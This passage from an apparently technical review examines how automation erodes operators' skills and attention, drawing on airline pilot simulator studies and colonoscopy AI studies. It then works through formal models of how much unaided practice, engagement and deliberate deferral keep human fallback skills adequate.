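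The pilots flew under three levels of automation. In the automated condition, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In the manual condition, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, while the autothrottle managed thrust. In the raw-data condition they had neither autopilot nor flight director and worked from the basic instruments. All three conditions included an arrival, with 48 assignments of each kind across the group:

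| Share of assignments missed on arrival | Automated | Manual | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed, by more than 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude, by more than 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but with only sixteen pilots, the test could easily have missed a real difference. During the hand-flown approaches, only a few pilots strayed far enough for a guidance needle to reach the end of its scale, and they quickly noticed and broke off the approach. Speed control was worse during missed approaches, when the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. In the two hand-flown conditions, pilots missed 14 of 64 speed assignments during these maneuvers.

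Few of the pilots had kept up this kind of flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they practised with both off. Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' control and instrument scanning were mostly intact but somewhat rusty.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route and draws it on a map. All sixteen had learned the method in their early training, and none still practised it. Fifteen of them tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. The errors came afterwards:

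- Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four didn't set the final approach course, and flew two or more nautical miles to one side of the point where a missed approach should begin.
- Three others announced that point at least three nautical miles too early or too late.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six didn't fly the published heading after the missed approach.

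Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. The pilots mostly had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally handles.

The researchers then secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument faults and introduced the faults, so all three were silent failures as the term is used here.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
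|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet |
| Heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, a far higher detection rate than in most monitoring experiments. But they were busy flying in a simulator, where people may expect trouble, so they would probably do worse on a quiet flight. They had more difficulty with the next steps, which a count of detections would not measure. All five pilots who didn't compare the lagging altimeter with another one strayed from their altitude. When the false airspeed led them into the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at most twice, and the other half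 triggered it 4 to 13 times.

As in the monitoring experiment, the researchers regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Off-task thoughts made up 20 percent of answers with the autopilot on, 12 percent in the manual condition and 7 percent with raw data. These thoughts had no significant relation to control errors, but they correlated with navigation errors at .56, accounting for about 30 percent of the variation. They also correlated at .76 with the number of stall warnings, which reflected how long a pilot struggled with the airspeed fault. The researchers didn't ask about thoughts during the faults, so this correlation uses each pilot's mind wandering over the whole session.

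The researchers suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the cognitive skills it replaces, while those who follow along keep them. If so, pilots could stay in practice without taking the controls. But the correlation of .56 comes from only sixteen pilots, and the true value could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Pilots whose attention drifts easily might also make more errors in any navigation exercise, even if they have lost no skill over the years. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same pilots before and after a long period of automated flying.

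The comparison between hand-eye and cognitive skills is also complicated by the pilots' unequal practice. Most still flew by hand now and then, but none had navigated by beacon alone. Their better control could therefore reflect more recent practice as much as a more durable skill, though Mengelkoch's experiment suggests that durability explains at least part of the gap. However, pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the faults no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

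### Recent practice and precision

Casner's error limits catch only large mistakes, and researchers who measured precision found clearer signs of loss. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand from raw data, following the radio beams of an instrument landing system. They grouped the pilots by fleet (short-haul or long-haul) and rank (captain or first officer). Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and the long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flight hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

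*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. The captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. The airline scheduled the pilots for the test as part of their duties, so confident pilots could not skew the results by volunteering.

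The scenario resembled an announced handover. After a long flight and a missed approach, the autopilot switched off and the pilot had to fly the rest by hand. Licensing standards allow a deviation of up to one dot on the guidance scale. Seven captains (26 percent) exceeded it, compared with two first officers (7 percent). The captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers', sideways and vertically, and the captains differed more from one another.

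The two groups in that comparison differed in age, rank and aircraft as well as practice. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The captains' recent simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly been practising manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann included captains and first officers from both fleets, so they could separate the effect of fleet from that of rank. But they couldn't assign pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul flying differs from short-haul in more than the number of landings.

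Ebbatson's work with a different group of pilots supports the same conclusion. Haslbeck and colleagues report that in his 2009 thesis he found manual flying performance was more closely related to practice in the weeks before the test than to career flight hours. Ebbatson expected the relationship to be stronger among long-haul pilots. In a 2010 paper, he and his co-authors also found some loss of hand-eye skill, which Casner and colleagues compare to the rustiness they saw in their own pilots.

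In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that airline pilots flying from raw data performed, on average, below the standard for an airline transport licence. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres without a briefing beforehand, and a check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 met the licence standard, and 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. Average grades ran from 3.2 for takeoffs to below 2.4 for holding, in which the aircraft circles a fixed point while it waits. Gillen points out that pilots almost never hold using raw data. Holding also requires keeping track of position and timing, so the low grade may reflect weak navigation as well as weak control.

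Every pilot had agreed beforehand, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Most also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. Operators' confidence is therefore poor evidence of how well they perform unaided, even when they admit to being out of practice.

Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large and small aircraft, which seems to contradict Haslbeck and Hoermann. But he had only 12 pilots of large aircraft and 18 of small ones, and he graded them on a five-point scale, which is much coarser than a continuous record of the flight path. Short-haul pilots land more often, but if they use the flight director, the extra landings give them little practice at the task Gillen tested.

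Studies disagree about whether manual skills have held up partly because they set different limits. Casner counted a deviation from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's limit was one dot. A pilot who drifts a dot and a half and comes back would pass Casner's test but fail Haslbeck's. Many of Gillen's 3s could also have passed under Casner's limits. Together the studies suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand usually keep control of the aircraft but fly it less precisely, and that the least practised pilots vary the most. A loss of precision that is harmless when the handover happens in cruise could be dangerous when it happens 200 feet above the runway.

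None of the airline studies tested the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the evidence for decay comes from comparisons between pilots, between skills, or with a licensing standard. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots once mastered hand-eye skills, and may not hold for a generation trained with less manual flying. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe the medical counterpart as "never-skilling", in which a trainee who relies on AI fails to acquire a skill. Decay rates don't apply to pilots who have never learned the skill being measured.

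### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Most evidence on how people's skills change after they use a machine-learning model comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which can become cancerous. AI detection tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' unaided searching changes once they start using such a tool. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

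Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to the date. Doctors working without the tool found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

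The drop might have other causes. The researchers did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, and Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to the unaided group. The paper doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time. The patients also differed between the periods, but not every difference would explain the drop. By Zhou's figures, the later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patient differences.

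Other outcomes were less worrying. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, not a statistically significant change, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates, which they took as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable. But centres that began with an unusually good three months would tend to fall back anyway.

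Even if AI caused the drop, disuse is an unlikely explanation. The doctors were still getting plenty of practice, averaging about 34 unaided examinations each in the later three months of the study, compared with 42 in the earlier three. Three months is also quick compared with the decay rates in Tatel's analysis. A change in habit fits better. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a detection tool was running. Doctors who grow used to waiting for a marker might keep searching that way when the tool is off. An operator with this habit may need a different remedy from one who has lost a skill.

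Later studies haven't reproduced the drop, though none repeated the design exactly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Three of the six got better and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 36.3 percent, but the change almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

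Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a poor first few dozen might not show in the average. And the confidence interval for this group includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

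A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, and those who started with low rates didn't change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could mask a loss. The colonoscopy evidence suggests that rapid deskilling is possible but far from established, and it doesn't provide a decay rate that a designer could apply elsewhere.

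### Making an estimate for a particular handover

For each skill on the list, the estimate needs a starting level, the time since the operator last used the skill unaided, and a rate of loss. The starting level should be the share of operators who fall outside the required limits on their first attempt soon after training. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share after a gap, *p₁*, follows from the starting share *p₀* and the effect size *d*, using the same function *z* as in signal detection:

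$$z(p_1) = z(p_0) - d$$

An average loss of skill that sounds moderate can multiply the number of pilots who fail. Suppose 5 percent of newly trained pilots stray outside the limits on a hand-flown approach. With Tatel's average loss for accuracy after six months, *d* = −0.72, the share rises to about 18 percent. After a year, with *d* = −1.18, it is about 32 percent.

The formula assumes that everyone declines by about the same amount, but Haslbeck's captains varied far more than the first officers. When the spread grows, more people fall outside the limits than one would expect from the change in the average. Recording how the weakest operators perform is therefore better than relying on the mean.

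Tatel's average rate is a reasonable and probably cautious starting point for estimating how fast pilots lose hand-eye control they once mastered. No comparable rate exists for navigation or fault diagnosis. Mengelkoch's result is a reason to expect a noticeable loss within four months if the operator neither does the task nor follows the automation closely. If a handover requires all four skills, the outcome may depend on the weakest one. Judging by Casner's pilots, that is more likely to be diagnosis or navigation than control.

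The estimate also treats a handover as one unit of practice, which none of these studies tested. To isolate the effect of handover frequency, researchers would have to give similar operators the same automation, vary only how often it hands over, and test their unaided performance months later. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared fleets with different amounts of flying, and Budzyń compared periods before and after a tool arrived. Tatel's analysis comes closest. It found that accuracy faded more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations per month, when people had occasional chances to perform a skill during the gap, although speed showed no clear benefit. But it only separated studies with some practice from studies with none, so it can't show how much each extra occasion helps. A real handover might teach more than a routine repetition because it is difficult and memorable, or less if it is over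 in a minute and nobody tells the operator what went wrong.

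## Calculating how much practice a given coverage leaves

Coverage determines how often an operator practises. To calculate how much skill that practice maintains, a designer also needs to know how much skill a person gains from each unaided case and loses between cases. Three papers from 2026 give formulas relating these quantities. Nobody has fitted the formulas to pilots, so their results are only illustrative. The formulas are mainly useful for showing which quantities matter most and so are worth measuring.

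### Where skill settles at a fixed coverage

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to an AI. For a deferring model, *p* is the coverage. The person's skill *s* runs from 0, the level people drift to without practice, to 1, the best possible performance. Each unaided task raises skill in proportion to the room left for improvement, 1 − *s*. Each delegated task lowers skill in proportion to *s* times a decay strength *D*. Skill stops changing when the gains and losses balance:

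$$(1-p)(1-s) = D\,p\,s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{1-p}{1-p+Dp}$$

*D* compares the skill lost from a delegated task with the skill gained from an unaided one. When *D* is 0.1, a person halfway up the scale loses a tenth as much from each delegated task as they gain from each unaided one. These small losses add up at high coverage because there are many more delegated tasks than unaided ones. Skill settles at 0.53 when coverage is 90 percent and at 0.09 when it is 99 percent.

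| Coverage | Skill if *D* = 0.01 | Skill if *D* = 0.1 | Skill if *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

When *D* is small, skill falls to half its maximum at a deferral rate roughly equal to *D*. Huang and Vishnoi use *D* = 2 in most of their figures, which is far more pessimistic than 0.1. They chose this value to show how the model behaves, and describe the model as a guide to qualitative patterns.

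The formula also gives the maximum coverage for a target skill level. Keeping skill at 0.9 limits coverage to about 53 percent when *D* is 0.1 and about 92 percent when *D* is 0.01.

One weakness is that the formula links decay to the number of delegated cases. Two pilots with the same coverage end up equally skilled even if one flies 40 times a month and the other 4. Tatel's meta-analysis measured loss by the month, which suggests that elapsed time matters too. A small change to the formula allows for this. Let *n* be the number of unaided cases per month, *a* the share of the remaining room for improvement that each case closes, and *m* the share of skill lost per month. Skill then settles at about

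$$s = \frac{a\,n}{a\,n + m}$$

If the loss is proportional, Tatel's half-life of about 6.5 months for accuracy gives an *m* of about 0.1. Nobody has measured *a* for handovers. If it is also 0.1, the pilot in the earlier counting example settles at 0.67 with 95 percent coverage, 0.29 with 99 percent and 0.04 with 99.9 percent. Any other unaided flying adds to *n*, so a pilot who regularly lands by hand would settle much higher.

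Both versions give the level at which skill eventually settles, which a pilot who starts out well trained may take a long time to reach. They also assume that every unaided case teaches the same amount, although the cases a model hands over are usually harder than average.

### When reliance follows performance

With fixed coverage there is only one level at which skill can settle. Huang and Vishnoi are more interested in people who choose how much to delegate, and who delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Let *A* be the AI's skill on the same scale, and measure errors by the squared distance from perfect performance. Skill and delegation then change together:

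$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)\big[(1-p)(1-s) - D\,p\,s\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)\big[(1-s)^2 - (1-A)^2\big]$$

The constant *k* sets how quickly people change their habits, and the factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep *s* and *p* between 0 and 1. Someone less skilled than the AI delegates more, practises less and gets worse, which makes the AI look even better by comparison, while someone more skilled delegates less and improves. The two stable outcomes are therefore full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

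People who start out delegating more than a critical share of their work slide towards full delegation, while those who start below it recover. The critical share is lower for less skilled people, so a beginner can cross it with only modest use of the AI. It also falls as the AI improves.

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate this with invented data. A person with skill 0.70 delegates 20 percent of tasks to an AI with skill 0.80. The estimated decay strength is about 2.4, which puts the critical share below 10 percent, so this person's skill is already declining. Over four periods, delegation rises to 38 percent and skill falls to 0.60.

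Pilots usually can't choose a landing model's coverage, but engineers could create the same loop by accident if they regularly updated the pilot's accuracy in the standard deferral rule. As the pilot got worse, the rule would give the pilot fewer cases, and so even less practice. Each update would be correct by the rule's own standard. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty for delegation has the opposite effect, because it changes reliance in the same way as making the AI less capable.

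The two extreme outcomes depend partly on the model's generous assumption that a person who never delegates eventually reaches perfect skill, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. This is why Huang and Vishnoi can prove that AI assistance that helps at first eventually leaves people performing worse than if they had never had it. If an AI lands aircraft more accurately than even a well-practised pilot, average performance could stay higher with the AI indefinitely, and the lost skill would matter only at a handover.

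### How much involvement keeps skill steady

A designer might instead ask how much involvement would stop an operator's skill from declining. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, answer this for a firm whose workers are less productive than its AI but have to take over when the AI fails. The firm chooses the workers' engagement *h*, the share of the workflow that it routes through them. Let *q* be the probability that the AI fails, *f* the rate at which workers learn and *g* the rate at which their skill erodes. In each period,

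$$\text{learning} = f\,h\,q\,(1-q)\times\text{gap}, \qquad \text{erosion} = g\,(1-h)\,(1-q)\times\text{gap}$$

where the gap is the difference between the AI's output and the worker's. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) reflects an assumption that workers learn from a combination of seeing the AI work and practising when it fails. Setting learning equal to erosion cancels both the gap and 1 − *q*, which leaves the minimum engagement:

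$$h = \frac{g}{f\,q + g}$$

With *f* = 1 and *g* = 0.05, the minimum is 33 percent when the AI fails 10 percent of the time and 83 percent when it fails 1 percent. A more reliable AI gives workers fewer failures to learn from, so they have to be more involved in everything else.

Engagement is broader than the deferral rate, because Singh and colleagues count closer review and hands-on work as well as more frequent escalation to the worker. Pilots might therefore reach 83 percent engagement by closely checking most of the landings a model flies, if checking teaches them enough, without the model having to hand over 83 percent of its landings.

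Two features of the model limit its usefulness to an airline. It assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they do, so it can't describe Bainbridge's expert who gradually becomes a novice. It also makes learning from failures proportional to engagement, so a worker with no engagement learns nothing from taking over. That seems unlikely for something as memorable as a real emergency.

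Singh and colleagues find that when workers can't change employers, a profit-maximising firm reduces their engagement as it expects failures to become rarer, because their skill is then less likely to pay off. Engagement therefore falls just as the minimum needed to preserve skill rises. If workers can change employers, the firm may invest even less, since they can take their skill with them, or it may invest more to attract people who want to keep learning.

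### Whether people learn mainly from failures

The steep rise from 33 to 83 percent depends on the assumption that learning requires failures. Singh and colleagues provide a general formula that allows for other kinds of learning. If *L* describes how much engaged workers learn at a given failure rate, minimum engagement becomes

$$h = \frac{g\,(1-q)}{f\,L + g\,(1-q)}$$

The original result uses *L* = *q*(1 − *q*). With the same values of *f* and *g*, other assumptions give very different answers:

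| What engaged workers learn from | AI fails 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mix of working AI and failures, *L* = *q*(1 − *q*) | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| Failures alone, *L* = *q* | 31% | 83% | 98% |
| The original mix plus a small constant amount, *L* = 0.05 + *q*(1 − *q*) | 24% | 45% | 49% |
| Working AI alone, *L* = 1 − *q* | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If people learn only from working AI, the failure rate drops out of the calculation. Even a small constant amount of learning keeps the minimum below 50 percent.

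The fixed-coverage formula is just as sensitive. Huang and Vishnoi consider a version in which studying the AI's output pulls a person's skill towards the AI's level. With *D* at 0.1, an AI skill of 0.9 and a pull as strong as decay, the person's skill at 99 percent coverage settles at 0.48 instead of 0.09. The pull would also lower the skill of anyone better than the AI.

Some evidence suggests that people learn less when working with AI than when working alone. Singh and colleagues cite research by Hamsa Bastani and others on high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor. The students solved more problems while they had the tutor, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used one. Singh and colleagues also cite Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. However,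 the programmers' results varied with how they used the assistant, and Casner's pilots may have kept more of their navigation skill if they mentally followed the automation. Operators probably learn something from a working model, and learn more if they work out their own answer before looking at the model's, though how much more is an open question for pilots.

The ratio of learning to erosion matters as much as the source of learning. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applies the same formula to several professions and assumes that people learn only from failures. He calculates a minimum engagement of 92 percent for radiology and 75 percent for software development, where he puts the AI's failure rates at 10 and 30 percent respectively. The earlier example also used a 10 percent failure rate but gave a minimum of 33 percent, because it assumes that people learn 20 times as fast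 as they forget. Bauer's figures imply that they learn about as fast as they forget.

### Why a better checker can leave less skill in reserve

Singh and colleagues treat workers' skill mainly as a fallback for when the AI fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study people whose skill is also useful while the automation works, and ask how much of that skill an organisation would choose to maintain. In their setting, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the checker is sometimes unavailable. The organisation knows that unused skill fades, and it pays for practice, training and the harm from every missed error.

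Gan and Gan measure the ability to detect errors by *d′*, as in signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{b + K + C}$$

Here *b* is the evidence available to people without special training, *K* is the contribution of trained human skill, and *C* is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when the checker is out of service. The false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Skill fades by 15 percent per period unless practice or training replaces it. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how informative their checkers are, and let each one choose the cheapest long-run plan. After a long spell without interruptions, the checker fails:

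| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill, *K* | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, people detect 99.3 percent of errors while it works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails. Someone without task-specific training would detect about 13 percent. The organisation has stopped routine practice and keeps only a little training, because in this model the first units of training cost less than practice.

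Extra skill adds little while the best checker is working. By the formula, raising *K* from 0.48 to 1.48 increases detection by about 0.2 percentage points when the checker is available, compared with about 16 points during an outage. The organisation weights each gain by how often it expects to receive it, and finds that the extra skill is usually not worth its cost.

Expected cost can fall even though people have become much worse at working alone. In the simulation the checker works 80 percent of the time. With the best checker, people miss about 0.7 percent of errors while it works and 41.3 percent during interruptions, averaged over each interruption. The overall miss rate is

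$$0.8 \times 0.7\% + 0.2 \times 41.3\% \approx 8.8\%$$

With the least informative checker, people miss only 23.0 percent during interruptions but about 13 percent the rest of the time, which gives an overall rate of 15.0 percent. The most informative checker also saves money on practice. With the same starting skill, the organisation's total cost per period, in the model's units, is 1.835 with the least informative checker and 0.701 with the most informative one.

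An organisation can keep most of this saving and still protect itself against outages. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always maintaining enough skill to detect half of the errors during an outage. With the best checker, this requirement adds 0.106 per period, or about 15 percent, which brings the total to about 0.81. That is still well below the 1.203 that the organisation would pay with the intermediate checker. In this example, the organisation does better to buy the best checker and pay separately to maintain a minimum level of skill.

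The organisation in these simulations bears all the losses from its errors. When Gan and Gan made it bear only 30 percent of them, the organisation with the intermediate checker kept far less skill, and its detection rate at the start of an outage fell from 50 to 23 percent.

Some of the model's assumptions don't suit the flight deck. It assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, but a deferring model tends to hand over when the case is difficult. Gan and Gan note that if errors are more frequent during interruptions, a plan based on equal rates leaves too little skill in reserve. The model also lets the organisation start rebuilding skill as soon as an outage begins, and after ten periods most of the difference between the checkers has gone. A pilot on approach has no time to rebuild skill, so the relevant figure is the one for the first moment of failure.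 That figure describes the worst case, a failure after a long uninterrupted spell. People with the best checker detected about 28 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, averaged over all the simulated interruptions.

The result also requires human skill and the checker to be substitutes, so that better automated evidence makes human evidence less valuable. Some tools have the opposite effect because only an expert can interpret their output. Gan and Gan describe their parameter values as illustrative, and the size of the drop from 99.3 to 21.5 percent applies only to their example. The direction of the effect is more general. They prove, for a two-period version of the decision, that a better checker never increases the amount of skill an organisation chooses to build, as long as skill and the checker are substitutes.

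### What it costs to keep people watching

Reliable AI also weakens the incentive to stay attentive, which Bastani and Cachon called the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 working paper. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people who review AI output spend most of their effort on output that is already correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as errors become rarer. A firm might then rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

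Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Their employer can't observe a worker's effort and pays only according to whether the final answers are correct. In a simple case, the worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, catches an AI error with probability *e* and bears an effort cost of *e*²/2. Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability *q*. A payment *w* for each correct answer therefore makes effort worth *wqe* to the worker, who does best by choosing *e* = *wq*. To obtain a given effort, the employer has to pay

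$$w = \frac{e}{q}$$

Getting the worker to catch half of the errors takes a payment of 5 when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time and 500 when it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The effort costs the worker only 0.125 in every case. More elaborate payment rules might slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues show that the required payment still increases without limit if it depends only on accuracy. They propose planting known AI errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker in this example will catch half of the errors no matter how reliable the AI is.

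The payment figures don't apply to pilots, because airlines don't pay them for each correct landing and they have a strong personal interest in landing safely. The reasoning about effort may still apply, because it matches the idea that people budget their attention.

Wharton also reports that oversight takes less effort when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know when to look. This is an argument for deferral, since the pilot doesn't have to search for difficult cases if the model flags them, but deferral doesn't help when the model fails without flagging anything.

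### What a practitioner has to measure

The three models require different inputs, but anyone who wants to use them to set a coverage for real operators will need roughly the following:

| Quantity | Why it matters | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases per operator per month | Determines practice more directly than average coverage does | Flight or work records, including practice outside handovers |
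| Loss of skill without practice | Sets *D*, *g* or *m* | Repeated unaided tests after gaps of different lengths |
| Gain from one unaided case | Determines how much practice is enough to offset the loss | Tests of similar operators with different amounts of practice |
| Learning from a working model | Can reduce minimum engagement from 83 to 5 percent in the example | Tests that compare operators who work out their own answer with operators who only watch |
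| Frequency and length of failures | Determines how often operators practise and how often they need their skill | Service records, with announced handovers and silent failures counted separately |
| Performance with and without the model | Shows how much of the team's accuracy would remain after a failure | The same operators tested in both conditions |

Each skill needs its own estimates, and the least practised operators matter as much as the average.

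Ordinary work records aren't enough to estimate skill, because the cases that reach the operator are an unusual selection. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. They then estimate *D* from how skill and delegation change from one period to the next. They treat each period as one unit of the model's time, which assumes a particular speed of learning. If real operators learn more slowly than this, the estimate of *D* will be wrong, so it is safer to measure learning and loss separately.

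Until those measurements exist, a designer can run the formulas with a range of plausible values and see whether the decision changes. At 99 percent coverage, a decay strength of 0.01 leaves a skill of 0.50, while 0.1 leaves 0.09. If an operator needs a skill of at least 0.4 to take over safely, a decay strength of 0.01 would permit 99 percent coverage, while 0.1 would limit coverage to about 94 percent.

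## Handing over cases the model could have handled

If 99 percent coverage leaves operators too little practice, a designer can give them more without making the model worse, by having the system sometimes pass them a case that the model would have handled correctly. This deliberate deferral may reduce accuracy on that case, but it is meant to help the operator perform better when the model can't continue.

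The designer has to decide which cases to hand over, how often and for how long, whether to tell the operator that a handover is practice, and when practice would be unsafe. These decisions depend on whether the practice is meant to restore attention or skill. Attention fades within a flight, so restoring it takes a handover on that flight. A few handovers spread over the season might be enough to restore skill, which fades over months. Nearly all the experiments are about attention.

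### Ten minutes with the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine watched the engines, and they had to notice when the routine failed. One group never got the engine task back. In a second group, everyone took it over for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the routine resumed. In a third group, only participants whose monitoring had so far fallen short of a set standard took it over for those ten minutes.

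During the first 40 minutes of automation, all the groups detected few of the failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes of automation. It didn't matter whether everyone got the task back or only the poor monitors did. Giving it back only to poor monitors requires fewer handovers, if someone can identify them.

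These were silent failures, so ten minutes of doing the task by hand made people better at noticing problems that nobody announced. It is less clear why. The manual spell may have refreshed their knowledge of how the gauges behave, or simply broken up the monitoring. It may also have led them to expect more faults, because someone doing the task by hand has to deal with every engine fault, not just the ones the automated routine misses. In the 1992 version of the simulation, that would have meant 16 faults in ten minutes instead of 2 or 7.

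The experiment tested one manual spell of one length, so an airline can't use it to determine whether a pilot on a ten-hour flight needs one such spell or one every hour.

### Short cycles of automation

Adaptive automation moves tasks between people and machines as conditions change. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished short cycles, in which control switches every few minutes, from long cycles, in which automation runs for a long time between brief manual spells. They thought long cycles were more likely to cause skill loss, but their experiments for the US Navy in the early 1990s tested only short ones.

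One of these was the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation did not perform significantly worse. They went through this cycle four times over two days. They did better on their other two tasks while automation handled the third, but this benefit was statistically reliable only early on. With practice they got better at doing all three tasks by hand, but they did not improve consistently when working alongside the automation. In a shorter report on the same experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues left open whether long cycles have drawbacks. A landing model that hands over once every few months has a far longer cycle than any they had in mind.

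Occasional questions about what the model has been doing might also keep operators involved without giving them control. In the Navy experiment, participants had to keep a mental count of small irregularities in the automated task, and after some blocks the experimenters asked for the total. Participants reported about 30 percent of the irregularities after the first block and nearly 60 percent after the fourth. The researchers think the questions prompted people to watch more closely, but the experiment had no comparison group that wasn't questioned.

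Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. On safety measures, such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, people with adaptive automation did about 0.30 standard deviations better than people with fixed automation or none (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.55). Many adaptive systems take work away from overloaded operators, so this modest gain may not apply to deliberate deferral, which gives work to underloaded ones.

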